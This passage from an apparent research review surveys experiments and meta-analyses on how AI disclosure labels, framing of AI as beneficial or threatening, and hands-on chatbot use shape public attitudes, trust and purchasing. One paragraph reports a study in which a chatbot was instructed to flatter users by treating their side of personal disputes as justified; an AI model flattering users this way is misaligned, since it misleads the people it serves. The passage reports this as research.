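The wording of a disclosure mattered too. Projects lost less when creators explained their use of AI in detail and in a personal voice, and lost more when the tone was very enthusiastic. In four further experiments, Wang and Liang randomly assigned people to read different edited versions of real disclosures, and stated willingness to pledge changed in the same directions. Who makes the disclosure may also matter. In Walton College's *Should Businesses Use AI to Respond to Online Reviews?*, the researcher Daniel Villanova says that consumers react less negatively when a firm discloses its own use of AI than when a review platform adds the tag.

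The strongest evidence on purchases comes from a randomised experiment on an Asian car-sales website, where the average vehicle cost about $62,000. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues divided 152,634 users into seven groups between November 2024 and August 2025. One group saw no summary of customer reviews. The other six saw a summary that was either balanced or wholly positive, with an "AI-Generated" label, a "Human Editor-Generated" label or no label. The appointment figures below measure how often users who viewed a car asked to consult a dealer about it.

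| Review summary | Users | Dealer appointments | Cars bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | 21,153 | 2.49% | 60 |
| Balanced, no label | 21,722 | 2.51% | 70 |
| Balanced, human label | 21,807 | 2.41% | 97 |
| Balanced, AI label | 22,571 | 2.97% | 38 |
| Positive only, no label | 21,830 | 2.70% | 85 |
| Positive only, human label | 21,824 | 2.70% | 110 |
| Positive only, AI label | 21,727 | 2.47% | 87 |

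When the summary was balanced, the AI label increased appointments but cut purchases from 70 to 38. The difference in purchase rates is a little over three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its exact size is uncertain because so few people bought a car.

Choi and colleagues argue that the label makes a summary more credible because people assume that AI has processed many reviews. Shoppers would then be more likely to book an appointment after reading praise and more hesitant to spend $62,000 after reading criticism. In support, they report that both effects were stronger for cars with more reviews.

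The wholly positive summaries don't fit this explanation. If the label made praise more believable, it should have increased appointments and purchases for these summaries too. Instead, appointments fell from 2.70% to 2.47%, and purchases were almost the same (87 compared with 85). Perhaps shoppers distrust an AI that finds no faults. The experiment still shows that one label can raise interest at one stage of a purchase and reduce sales at the next. A study that asked only a single question about purchase intention would miss this.

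Advertising data also suggest that people react to AI when they recognise it. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* describes a study of advertisements made by human experts, altered by AI or created entirely by AI. In a field test, those created entirely by AI drew up to 19% more clicks. But disclosing the use of AI cut the click rate by about 31.5%, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*.

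A much larger study, *AI Disguise*, covers more than 16 billion displays of online advertisements and 116 million clicks. Advertisements with AI-generated images got more clicks than those with human-made images, but only if the AI-generated images did not look AI-generated. The study did not randomise how artificial an image looked. Images that look AI-generated may also be worse in quality, so the result is weaker evidence about labels than the field test.

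An industry experiment found no such penalty. ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds* reports that 900 Americans watched video advertisements with one of four kinds of AI disclosure or none, and that the disclosures did not appear to reduce measures of brand and advertising performance. MediaScience ran the study with an AI video platform, which would benefit from that result. But both results may be right, since someone can notice a label, think no less of the brand and still not click.

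### Labels on news articles and messages

A label on an article could change what readers think of the article, its subject or both. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested this in mid-2024 with 3,861 British adults. The participants came from a panel that recruits people at randomly chosen addresses, so the results are a better guide to the British public than those of most such experiments, which rely on people who sign up to take surveys.

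All participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The article was laid out like a BBC News page and described a Welsh trial that paid 500 people £1,600 a month. For half the participants, it ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The other half saw no statement about who had written it. The researchers also varied whether the article presented only the policy's benefits or also its drawbacks.

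The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and interest in learning more about the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. Both drops are small but unlikely to be due to chance. Support for the policy (−0.022 points) and concern about misinformation in online news barely changed. The label lowered perceived accuracy by about the same amount for one-sided and balanced articles.

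The result is consistent with anything from a fall in support of about 0.11 points to a rise of about 0.06, so a large loss is very unlikely but a tiny one is possible. As with names, a changed impression may have only a weak effect on views on policy. Wang and colleagues suggest that support for a policy reflects longer-held political views, which would make it harder to change than a first impression of an article.

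They suspect that the lower accuracy ratings reflect AI aversion, a less favourable response to an AI than to a human doing the same task. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the comparison group saw no label and could guess who or what the author was. The label also named ChatGPT, so some readers may have been reacting to that product rather than to AI in general.

Half of the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism. The label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points among people who had not read the explanation, but by only about 0.08 among those who had. Wang and colleagues had expected the explanation to make the label more damaging. They think it made AI seem more normal instead. If they are right, the penalty may have shrunk as more people have started using chatbots since 2024. However, this unexpected result came from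 one of many tests and only just passed the usual threshold for significance.

Two other experiments found that labels had little influence on people's conclusions. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested messages about public policy on 1,601 Americans. The messages changed people's views about as much with an AI label as without one. The label also made no significant difference when participants were grouped by knowledge or by experience with AI.

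*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment that recruited 2,800 people. Participants talked about a personal dispute with a chatbot that had been instructed to treat the participant's actions as justified. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot was not human, and others saw a warning about its tendency to flatter, with or without a description of the harm this can do. The banners changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not change its influence on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

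Many people may also fail to notice or remember a label. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a real news photograph or a closely matched AI image, with or without a line stating the picture's source. Participants then chose whether to request the news site's weekly newsletter, a small action rather than a rating, although the researchers never sent it. In each group, between 36.5% and 39.3% requested it, and none of the differences was significant. The experiment could have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

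When Adena and colleagues asked about the picture afterwards, only 52% of those who had seen the labelled AI image said that AI had made it, compared with 47% of those who had seen the real photograph without a credit. The label can hardly have changed the average response much, because so few people took it in.

The researchers also report that the AI image raised newsletter requests by about ten percentage points among people who misjudged the picture's origin and lowered them by a similar amount among people who judged it correctly. They conclude that beliefs drive demand, but the comparison shows only that people who suspected AI requested the newsletter less often. Among those who misjudged the picture, people shown the AI image thought it was real, and people shown the real photograph thought it was AI. The pattern could appear even if beliefs had no effect, because people judged the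 picture after deciding whether to request the newsletter, and those who disliked the article may have been readier to call its picture fake. A second analysis, which used only the differences in belief caused by random assignment, found that suspecting AI lowered ratings of the news site's quality but had no clear effect on newsletter requests.

Wang and colleagues used a single topic, so their experiment can't show whether a label helps readers tell true claims from false ones. An experiment in the *Journal of Science Communication* tested this with more than 400 people who read social-media-style science posts. The Debrief reports that an AI label made accurate posts seem less credible and false ones more credible. If that result holds more widely, a label meant to protect readers from misinformation would make them worse at spotting it. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust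 in True Science Posts* notes that the experiment used only text, left out likes and reposts, and was set on a Chinese platform, where attitudes to AI may differ from those in the West. Lin, one of the researchers, proposes adding a second line to the label to warn readers about the content, but says the idea needs further testing.

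## What two decades of experiments show when pooled

The result of any one experiment depends on the product, the task and the participants. A meta-analysis pools many experiments to estimate the average effect and how much it varies. In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effects from 172 studies with 76,142 participants, reported in 72 articles published between 2002 and 2023. Each effect is one comparison expressed as Cohen's d, and many studies supply several, such as one for trust and another for willingness to use the AI.

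The average effect was −0.21, so people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to the alternative.

### The alternative was usually a person

Nearly all of these experiments compared AI with a human doing the same task. Participants might read that either a doctor or an algorithm had made a diagnosis, then say how much they trusted it. The average of −0.21 therefore measures aversion to AI relative to a human. A manufacturer can't use it to predict what will happen if it prints "AI-powered" on a washing machine, because the comparison there is with the same machine without the label.

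The results also varied with the human's expertise. *Descriptive Statistics*, the statistical output the team published with the article, reports an average of −0.27 across 355 effects in which the human was an expert and 0.01 across 83 in which the human was not. Some of what looks like dislike of AI may therefore be respect for experts such as doctors and financial advisers. But the two groups of studies may differ in other ways, and the average for non-experts could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.17 to 0.19.

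Aversion to AI also depended on how good the AI was said to be. The average effect was −0.53 when a study presented the AI as worse than the human, −0.23 when it presented the two as equally good, and −0.11 when it presented the AI as better. The negative effect for equally good AI suggests that aversion isn't only a low opinion of what AI can do, but some participants may not have believed that the AI was as good as the human.

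A newer meta-analysis, by Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026), comes closer to the manufacturer's question. *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* pooled 468 effects, including cases where a firm added AI to a process that had not used it and cases where AI replaced people. Customers again responded less favourably on average. The researchers attribute this to prejudice against AI, but an average can't establish that, because customers may have good reasons to prefer a person, such as wanting someone who can make an exception for them.

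### A small average and a wide spread

Zehnle and colleagues' statistical model treats each result as a sum of four parts:

observed effect = overall average + article's deviation + effect's own deviation + chance error

The article's deviation is what all the effects from one article share, perhaps because the same team used the same methods. The effect's own deviation is how it differs from the others in that article. The model estimates a variance of about 0.11 for the first and 0.14 for the second, or 0.25 in total. The square root of that total, 0.5, is the standard deviation of the true effects after chance error has been removed, and it is more than twice the average effect. Over half of the variance lies within articles, so even a team that uses its usual methods can get quite different results from one comparison to the next.

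Two intervals describe this result. The 95% confidence interval, −0.29 to −0.14, concerns the average, which the researchers know fairly precisely because they have so much data. The 95% prediction interval is the range that should contain the true effect in a new experiment of the same general kind:

−0.21 ± 1.97 × 0.50 = −1.20 to 0.78

This range runs from a strong preference for the human to a strong preference for the AI. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 34% of them would favour AI, because zero lies 0.21/0.50 = 0.42 standard deviations above the average. About a fifth would favour it by more than 0.2, and more than a quarter would favour the human by more than 0.5.

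The true effects may not follow a bell curve, but another meta-analysis found a similar spread without assuming that they do. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 effects from experiments that compared AI with humans and found an average of −0.15. A quarter of the observed effects were above 0.26 in favour of AI. This is only a rough check, because chance error makes observed effects more spread out than true ones and the two meta-analyses probably share many studies.

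In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Qin and colleagues pooled 442 effects to explain when people prefer AI. People favoured AI (d = 0.27) when they saw it as more capable than humans at a task and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they favoured humans (d = −0.50). MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of a task where people tend to favour AI, and therapy and job interviews as examples where they tend to favour humans.

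This theory explains only part of the spread. After Qin and colleagues removed eight outliers, true effects in the group of tasks that favour AI still had a standard deviation of 0.31. By the same bell-curve calculation, about a fifth of those effects would favour the human.

### Robots, feelings and kinds of task

Zehnle and colleagues also calculated separate averages by type of AI, type of response and publication date. Some effects did not fit any category, so the category counts do not always add up to 440.

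| Group | Effects | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 13 | −0.83 |
| Algorithms | 215 | −0.24 |
| AI assistants | 98 | −0.22 |
| AI systems | 102 | −0.17 |
| Feelings | 161 | −0.31 |
| Behaviour | 131 | −0.22 |
| Judgements of ability | 121 | −0.11 |
| Published before 2010 | 14 | −0.33 |
| Published 2010–2014 | 29 | −0.47 |
| Published 2015–2019 | 97 | −0.42 |
| Published 2020–2023 | 300 | −0.12 |

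The figure for robots stands out. In *Not all AI is created equal*, an article from her business school, Esade, Valenzuela says that labels that emphasise a physical body, such as "robot", trigger much stronger negative responses. But researchers who write "robot" are usually studying a machine with a body, which may do a different job from the software that other teams study, so the gap combines the effects of the name, the machine and the task. When Langer and colleagues randomised the name alone, people trusted a "robot" no less than an "artificial intelligence".

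The robot average also comes from only 13 effects. In another meta-analysis, Qin and colleagues found the reverse, that people were more favourable to robots than to algorithms. *The Robot Human Paradox* (Oliveira Santini and Thaichon, 2025) pooled 147 effects from customer service and found that robots generally led to less positive emotion and weaker intentions than human staff did. That supports the view that customers prefer people to robots, but not that they prefer algorithms to robots.

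Esade's article blames the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a machine that looks almost human. The evidence is mixed. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, AI with humanlike features got a less negative response than AI without them (−0.07 compared with −0.23), though the difference could be due to chance. Li and colleagues found that humanlike features lowered acceptance by 0.38 standard deviations, but only 18 of their effects involved such features.

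The evidence is firmer that people mind AI less when it has less power to act. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average effect was −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.34 standard deviations lower for AI that carries out a task than for AI that only gives advice. Their regression held 21 other features of the studies constant, such as whether the task involved moral judgement or private data.

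The type of task probably matters too. Zehnle and colleagues report averages of −0.45 for law and public safety and −0.40 for social welfare, but only −0.12 for operations and management. Transport had the most negative average, −0.80, but that average comes from only seven effects.

People's feelings about AI were more negative than their judgements of its ability, and the difference of 0.20 is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002). This fits Cicek and colleagues' argument that the words "artificial intelligence" reduce emotional trust.

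### Why aversion fell in the newer studies

The average effect shrank from −0.42 in articles published between 2015 and 2019 to −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. The change of 0.30 is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It looks more like a single step than a steady decline over two decades, because the average effect was no weaker in 2015–2019 than in the few studies from before 2010.

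Judgements of ability moved from −0.31 to 0.02 between the last two periods, so participants in the newer studies rated AI about as capable as the human. Feelings became much less negative, moving from −0.60 to −0.17. The average for behaviour went from −0.32 to −0.19, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The data can't support Esade's claim that resistance has fallen especially since 2022, when ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E appeared. The newest articles in the collection are from 2023, and researchers often run experiments a year or more before publication. Most participants in the 2020–2023 group probably answered before they had ever used ChatGPT, so something else must explain most of the fall.

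The fall may reflect a change in what researchers studied. Robots can't explain much of it, because they account for only 13 effects. Even if all 13 came from 2015–2019, they would make up only 13% of that period's 97 effects. With robots at −0.83, the other 84 effects would need a simple average of about −0.36 to produce the period's overall −0.42, and −0.36 is still three times the later figure.

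A shift from comparisons with human experts to comparisons with non-experts could not explain the fall alone either. If all 83 comparisons with non-experts came from 2020–2023 rather than 2015–2019, they would make up 28% of the later group. They were 0.28 less negative than comparisons with experts, so the shift would account for a change of about 0.08 (28% of 0.28), roughly a quarter of the fall. Several such shifts together could still explain a good deal of the fall.

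Li and colleagues tested this better by including publication date in their regression. With the other features held constant, acceptance of AI rose by 0.02 standard deviations a year (p = 0.027), or 0.2 over a decade. Aversion probably did decline, then, though perhaps by less than the raw averages suggest.

But no regression can correct for a feature that nobody measured, such as what researchers found interesting at the time. MIT's article describes an influential 2015 paper that found people forgive errors by algorithms less readily than errors by humans, and a widely noted 2019 paper that found people preferred advice from algorithms. After 2019, researchers had more reason to look for tasks for which people would prefer AI. That could have moved the average towards zero even if public attitudes had not changed. Repeating the same experiment with new participants every few years would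 show whether attitudes had changed or only the choice of tasks.

*Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, 2026), which draws on 1,191 effects, states that customers still tend to react more negatively to automated agents than to human ones. Milder reactions to particular systems are also compatible with the rising concern about AI in polls, since people can accept a scheduling program and still worry about AI as a whole.

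### Whether aversion shrinks in realistic studies

Zehnle and colleagues also say that effects shrink as studies gain "ecological validity", or resemblance to real life. If so, the experiments exaggerate how much people will resist AI in practice. *Descriptive Statistics* reports separate tests of four features that make a study more realistic.

| Feature | Effects with it | Average with it | Average without it | p-value of difference |
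|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field setting | 21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | 0.80 |
| Incentives that give answers real consequences | 52 | −0.16 | −0.22 | 0.54 |
| Observed behaviour | 67 | −0.14 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| Richer material than text alone | 43 | −0.26 | −0.20 | 0.68 |

These figures don't support the claim that effects shrink in more realistic studies. None of the differences is significant, and those for field settings and richer material are in the opposite direction. The output doesn't include a test that combines the features into one measure of realism.

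The averages for incentives, observed behaviour and field settings are not significantly different from zero, although the field average is more negative than the other two. All three come from few effects and are too uncertain to show that aversion disappears when something is at stake.

The same uncertainty means the claim could still be true. The difference for observed behaviour is 0.09 with a standard error of 0.08, so the real difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.07 to 0.25. At the top of that range, people would show no aversion in their behaviour.

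More realism might even increase aversion. In studies where each participant responded to both the AI and the human, the average was −0.38, twice the −0.19 in studies where each participant saw only one (p = 0.04). A patient who can choose between a doctor and an app also sees both options. Qin and colleagues also found that people were less favourable to AI when they saw both, but Li and colleagues found no difference.

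Other meta-analyses give mixed evidence. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.36 standard deviations higher when participants could earn a reward for doing well, which supports Zehnle and colleagues. But acceptance was 0.27 standard deviations lower when studies measured behaviour rather than attitudes, which does not. Qin and colleagues also found people more favourable to AI in their attitudes than in their behaviour.

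In *Automated Versus Human Agents*, Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) pooled a much larger set of 943 effects and reached the opposite conclusion. Aalborg University dates the data to 2000–2023. Customers were sometimes sceptical of robots, chatbots and algorithms, but they chose and bought from them about as readily as they did with human staff.

The findings may conflict because the studies cover different kinds of decisions. Gelbrich and colleagues studied marketing roles such as serving coffee, answering inquiries and recommending products. Qin and colleagues' collection includes experiments on medical diagnosis and job applications, and Li and colleagues' includes hiring and court decisions. People who distrust a program screening their job application have much more reason to ask for a human than people who distrust a robot serving them coffee, because they have more to lose.

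## Experiments that describe AI as a benefit or a threat

Politicians, companies and campaigners usually describe what a technology will do, such as cure diseases or put people out of work, as well as naming it. These descriptions are emphasis frames. To test their influence, researchers give one group a hopeful text and another an alarming one, then ask both groups about AI. Most of the questions are about AI as a whole rather than one machine doing one task, so the answers are more directly relevant to politics than the results of the pooled experiments on AI aversion.

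### A single sentence for or against AI

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) used very short texts in a March 2020 survey of 1,936 adults from a panel designed to represent the American public. Everyone read a definition of AI. One group then read that, according to some people, AI can make us safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another read that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and could end humanity. A third group read both statements in random order, and a fourth read neither.

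Participants then rated how much they supported the development of AI, public funding for AI research and a complete ban on AI. The researchers reversed the scores for the ban and averaged the three answers on a scale from 0 to 4. Support averaged 2.59 among participants who read the hopeful sentence, 2.41 among those who read the alarming one and 2.50 among those who read neither. The difference between the hopeful and alarming groups was statistically significant but small (d = 0.17).

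Support in each group that read a sentence differed by 0.09 points, or about 0.1 standard deviations, from support in the group that read neither. With about 480 people each, the groups were too small to reliably detect an effect of that size. The study therefore shows that the two sentences led to different answers, but not whether the hopeful one raised support, the alarming one lowered it, or both.

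Bingaman and colleagues also varied the pictures that went with the text. Some people saw Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, others saw friendly household robots, and others saw murderous machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but they did in combination with the text. Support ranged from 2.70 among people who saw the hopeful sentence with voice assistants to 2.22 among those who saw the alarming sentence with film villains.

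Pictures had less influence than that half-point range suggests. The experiment had 16 combinations with about 120 people in each, and chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 0.3 points between the highest and lowest of 16 such averages. Still, the highest and lowest averages came from the combinations in which text and picture agreed most, as one would expect if each made the other easier to interpret.

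### AI as a help or a harm to the environment

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave people a full paragraph containing figures. They recruited Americans through the online platform Prolific and analysed responses from 2,142 of them. The hopeful text said that AI could cut buildings' energy use by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% in combination with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The alarming text said that adding AI such as ChatGPT to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. Half of the readers in each group were told that the figures came from a scientist, and the other half that they came from the news. A control group read nothing.

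Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows the change compared with the control group, and an asterisk marks changes the researchers found statistically significant.

| Outcome | Hopeful text | Alarming text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI helps the environment | +20.5* | −29.4* |
| Belief that AI helps humanity | +1.8 | −10.5* |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4* |
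| Support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4* | −6.3* |
| Preference for an AI-enabled thermostat | +11.2* | +2.3 |
| Expected future use of chatbots | −0.6 | −9.3* |
| Likelihood of buying a chatbot subscription | +8.0* | −4.1 |

The alarming version shifted readers' beliefs about AI's effect on the environment, but their beliefs stayed less extreme than the text. When asked what the text said about this effect, they gave answers below −70 on average. Their own belief averaged about −21, compared with 8.5 in the control group. A journalist was about as persuasive a source as a scientist.

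Brodeur and colleagues write in their abstract that the hopeful text lowered support for regulation, but the 4.2-point drop missed their threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069). That threshold was also lenient, because they used one-sided tests, which test for a change only in the predicted direction. In an ordinary two-sided test, the 5.4-point rise after the alarming text would also narrowly miss the threshold (p of about 0.054).

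Comparing the two texts with each other gives stronger evidence than comparing either with the control group, which was only about half as large as either set of readers. Support for regulation was 9.7 points higher after the alarming text than after the hopeful one. If the five groups were about equal in size, that gap is roughly four times its standard error, with a d of about 0.2. Policy views thus differed about as much between readers of the two paragraphs of statistics as between readers of Bingaman and colleagues' single sentences, although the two teams asked different questions.

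The texts changed beliefs far more than policy views. Readers of the hopeful and alarming texts differed by about 50 points in their beliefs about the environment, but by only about 10 in their support for regulation. Every group favored stricter rules on average, with support well above zero at about 37 after the hopeful text, 42 after no text and 47 after the alarming one.

People who read any of the texts rated themselves about 4 to 5 points less informed about AI and the environment than people in the control group did. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that these readers had not previously tried to reconcile AI's energy use with its potential to save energy. Some people in the control group probably reported confidence in an opinion they had hardly thought about, as Converse would have predicted.

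### Whether alarm has more effect than hope

Brodeur and colleagues found that the hopeful text made people keener on AI-enabled thermostats, fridges and washing machines, while the alarming text did not clearly change their preferences. Only the alarming text had a detectable effect on beliefs about humanity.

The topics of the two texts may explain both results. The hopeful text described energy savings in buildings, so it was directly relevant to thermostats and to subsidies for heating and cooling. The alarming text described AI in general and named ChatGPT, so it was more relevant to chatbot use and to AI's effect on humanity. Brodeur and colleagues offer this explanation for the results on subsidies and humanity, and it also fits the results on thermostats and chatbot use. But it does not explain why the hopeful text made people more likely to say they would buy a chatbot subscription.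 The researchers think that people group very different technologies under the name "AI", in which case praise for one product can benefit another.

Bingaman and colleagues used more closely matched sentences, both about AI in general, and found no asymmetry. Support rose by 0.09 points after the hopeful sentence and fell by 0.09 after the alarming one. Both estimates are imprecise, so one sentence may have had a larger effect than the other. A good test would use hopeful and alarming texts about the same application, with claims that readers in a separate study had judged equally strong.

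### Extinction and present-day harms

Some critics of the industry, including Emily Bender, argue that talk of AI causing human extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in total. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

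One group of participants saw five headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, another saw five about its present-day harms, and a third saw five about its benefits. Each headline came with a short opening text. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone or political slant. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

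The headlines about catastrophe increased people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Hou and colleagues' participants also changed their views after reading articles on catastrophic risk.

In the first experiment, people who had read about catastrophe were also 0.18 points more inclined to think that AI could cause present-day harms, whereas concern about those harms should have fallen if the critics were right. In the third experiment, the increase was only 0.12 points and was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because the team had preregistered 69 hypotheses.

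One result supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present-day harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The third experiment did not reproduce the drop. Its estimate was a rise of 0.11 points, consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. The third experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and because participants rated every harm, rather than one chosen at random as in the second. It rules out a large distraction effect on these ratings, but a small effect remains possible.

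In the third experiment, people in every group, including those shown headlines about extinction, also thought AI was more likely to cause present-day harms than catastrophes. They rated the two about equally serious if they happened.

These ratings test only part of the critics' argument. A person can rate every harm as serious, but the critics also worry about newspaper front pages, parliamentary timetables and research budgets, which are limited. Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings in their first two experiments, but their published conclusion rests on the ratings. The ratings show that individual readers can worry about both kinds of risk at once, but they do not show whether institutions divide their attention in the same way.

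### Job losses and trust in democracy

How AI is described may also affect opinions on other subjects. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) began with a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Respondents tended to think that AI destroys more jobs than it creates, and those who thought so were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology, even after controlling for their political views, social background and attitudes to technology.

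The survey is older than its publication date suggests. *Belief in science-related conspiracy theories is not just a matter of knowledge* describes a European Commission poll with the same number of respondents and countries, and dates it to April and May 2021, well before ChatGPT. The pessimism was also mild, with an average answer of 3.16 on a five-point scale whose midpoint is 3, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*.

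A survey like this cannot show whether distrust of government or the expectation of job losses came first. People who already distrust their government may expect it to handle new technology badly, and so expect more job losses. Granulo and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which people read about a future where AI either eliminates more jobs than it creates or creates more than it eliminates. The preprint described one such experiment, with 400 Americans. The published version has two larger ones, with nationally representative samples of 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States.

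In both countries, people who read about job losses reported a greater erosion of trust in democracy than people who read about new jobs. They were also less willing to take part in political decisions about AI. The comparison is between two opposite stories, so the job-loss story may have lowered trust, the new-jobs story may have raised it, or both.

ScienceBlog describes the effect in the United Kingdom as "very large". That would be surprising, because Bingaman and colleagues and Brodeur and colleagues found differences of about 0.2 standard deviations in views on AI policy, which is much more closely related to what their participants had read. One possible reason for a larger effect is that participants were imagining the future described in the text. Someone may predict that mass unemployment would damage trust in democracy without trusting democracy any less today.

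In the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, Granulo says that beliefs about AI are not fixed, so communicators could change them by stressing that democratic choices can shape how AI affects jobs. That may work, but the experiments did not test it. Participants read a forecast that AI would create jobs, and a message about democratic control might have a different effect.

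The results also suggest that fear of AI doesn't always lead to political pressure. Brodeur and colleagues' alarming text seems to have made people somewhat more favourable to regulation, while Granulo and colleagues' text made people less willing to get involved. The same person could react in both ways, wanting stricter rules but doubting that politicians will listen. Stated willingness is also weaker evidence than an action such as signing a petition.

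### Using AI instead of reading about it

Many people now form their opinion of AI by using it. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, tested the effect of direct experience on 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom in July 2023. Everyone did three written tasks. They improved a rude and badly spelled email about a dispute at work, judged which of two texts on universal basic income was more persuasive, and answered questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 people to use ChatGPT for these tasks, told the other 537 not to, and offered a bonus to the best 10% in each group.

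The table shows how many people in each group then agreed with a statement or thought an outcome likely.

| Statement | Told not to use ChatGPT | Encouraged to use it |
|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% |
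| A machine or software will replace my job within five years | 19.1% | 16.4% |
| I will lose my job for lack of technology skills within five years | 9.2% | 9.4% |

The first four differences are statistically significant and the last two are not. Haslberger and colleagues had predicted that people who saw what ChatGPT could do would worry more about their jobs. Instead, the share who expected a machine to replace them fell by 2.7 percentage points, though the true change probably lies between a fall of about 7 points and a rise of about 2.

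Half an hour with a chatbot reduced support for government limits by 8.3 percentage points, or a little under 0.2 standard deviations, compared with doing the same tasks unaided. Support for regulation differed by about as much between readers of the hopeful and alarming texts in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment. Because that difference combines the effects of two opposite messages, the chatbot had a stronger effect than the hopeful text alone. A majority in both the chatbot and unaided groups still favoured limits, as did a majority of those who read the texts.

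Users became more positive about AI, but they also became more supportive of government retraining programmes, by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. They also placed themselves slightly further to the left politically. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users expected to gain from AI themselves but thought other people would need help. The researchers proposed this explanation after their original prediction failed, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

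The fall in perceived threat has at least two possible causes. People may have found ChatGPT useful, and most of those who used it rated it as useful. They may also have noticed weaknesses that made it seem too limited to endanger humanity, even if it was helpful for everyday tasks such as email. When the researchers asked everyone to write about AI and the labour market, users gave slightly more space to the technology's limitations and slightly less to job losses than other participants did. If noticing these weaknesses was an important cause, a more capable system might be less reassuring than the ChatGPT of 2023.

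The participants were also unusual. For privacy reasons the researchers could include only people who already had a ChatGPT account, and when YouGov polled 34,211 people in spring 2023, only about 16% had one. About two-thirds of the participants were men and nearly 80% had a degree. Many were still novices, since 23% said they never used their account. But all of them had at least signed up, and people who have avoided the technology altogether might react differently to being asked to use it.

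In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) report two German experiments from August 2025, one in which people only read about AI and one that also had them use a chatbot. In the first, 862 people read a hopeful or an alarming article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Trust in the AI was 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale after the hopeful article. In the second, 868 people read a hopeful or an alarming article about AI and labour shortages, then questioned a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces and rated it. Which article they had read made no significant difference to their trust in that chatbot.

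The figures do not support the conclusion that direct experience cancels the effect of a text. The first experiment had three versions of each article, which described the chatbot in human-like terms, in machine-like terms or in neither. The 0.43-point difference applies only to the version with neither. The researchers estimated a difference close to zero for the other two versions, and the average over all three is about 0.14 points. In the second experiment, the average difference was about 0.09 points. Chance could explain both averages and the small gap between them.

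The articles also had different subjects, and people rated the system they had read about only in the first experiment. A fairer comparison would give everyone the same article, let a random half use the system it describes, and then ask everyone the same questions. Haslberger and colleagues propose a similar experiment that combines hands-on use with a text, to find out what people conclude when the two conflict.

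### Opposing messages and the passage of time

Outside an experiment, people who hear that AI will save energy often hear about its electricity use as well. Of these teams, only Bingaman and colleagues gave one group both sides. Support in that group averaged 2.55, between the averages for the hopeful and alarming sentences and close to the 2.50 of people who had read neither. This is consistent with opposing messages cancelling out, but the evidence is weak because the group did not differ significantly from any of the others. Its 0.14-point difference from the alarming group would be statistically significant on its own, but not after correcting for multiple comparisons.

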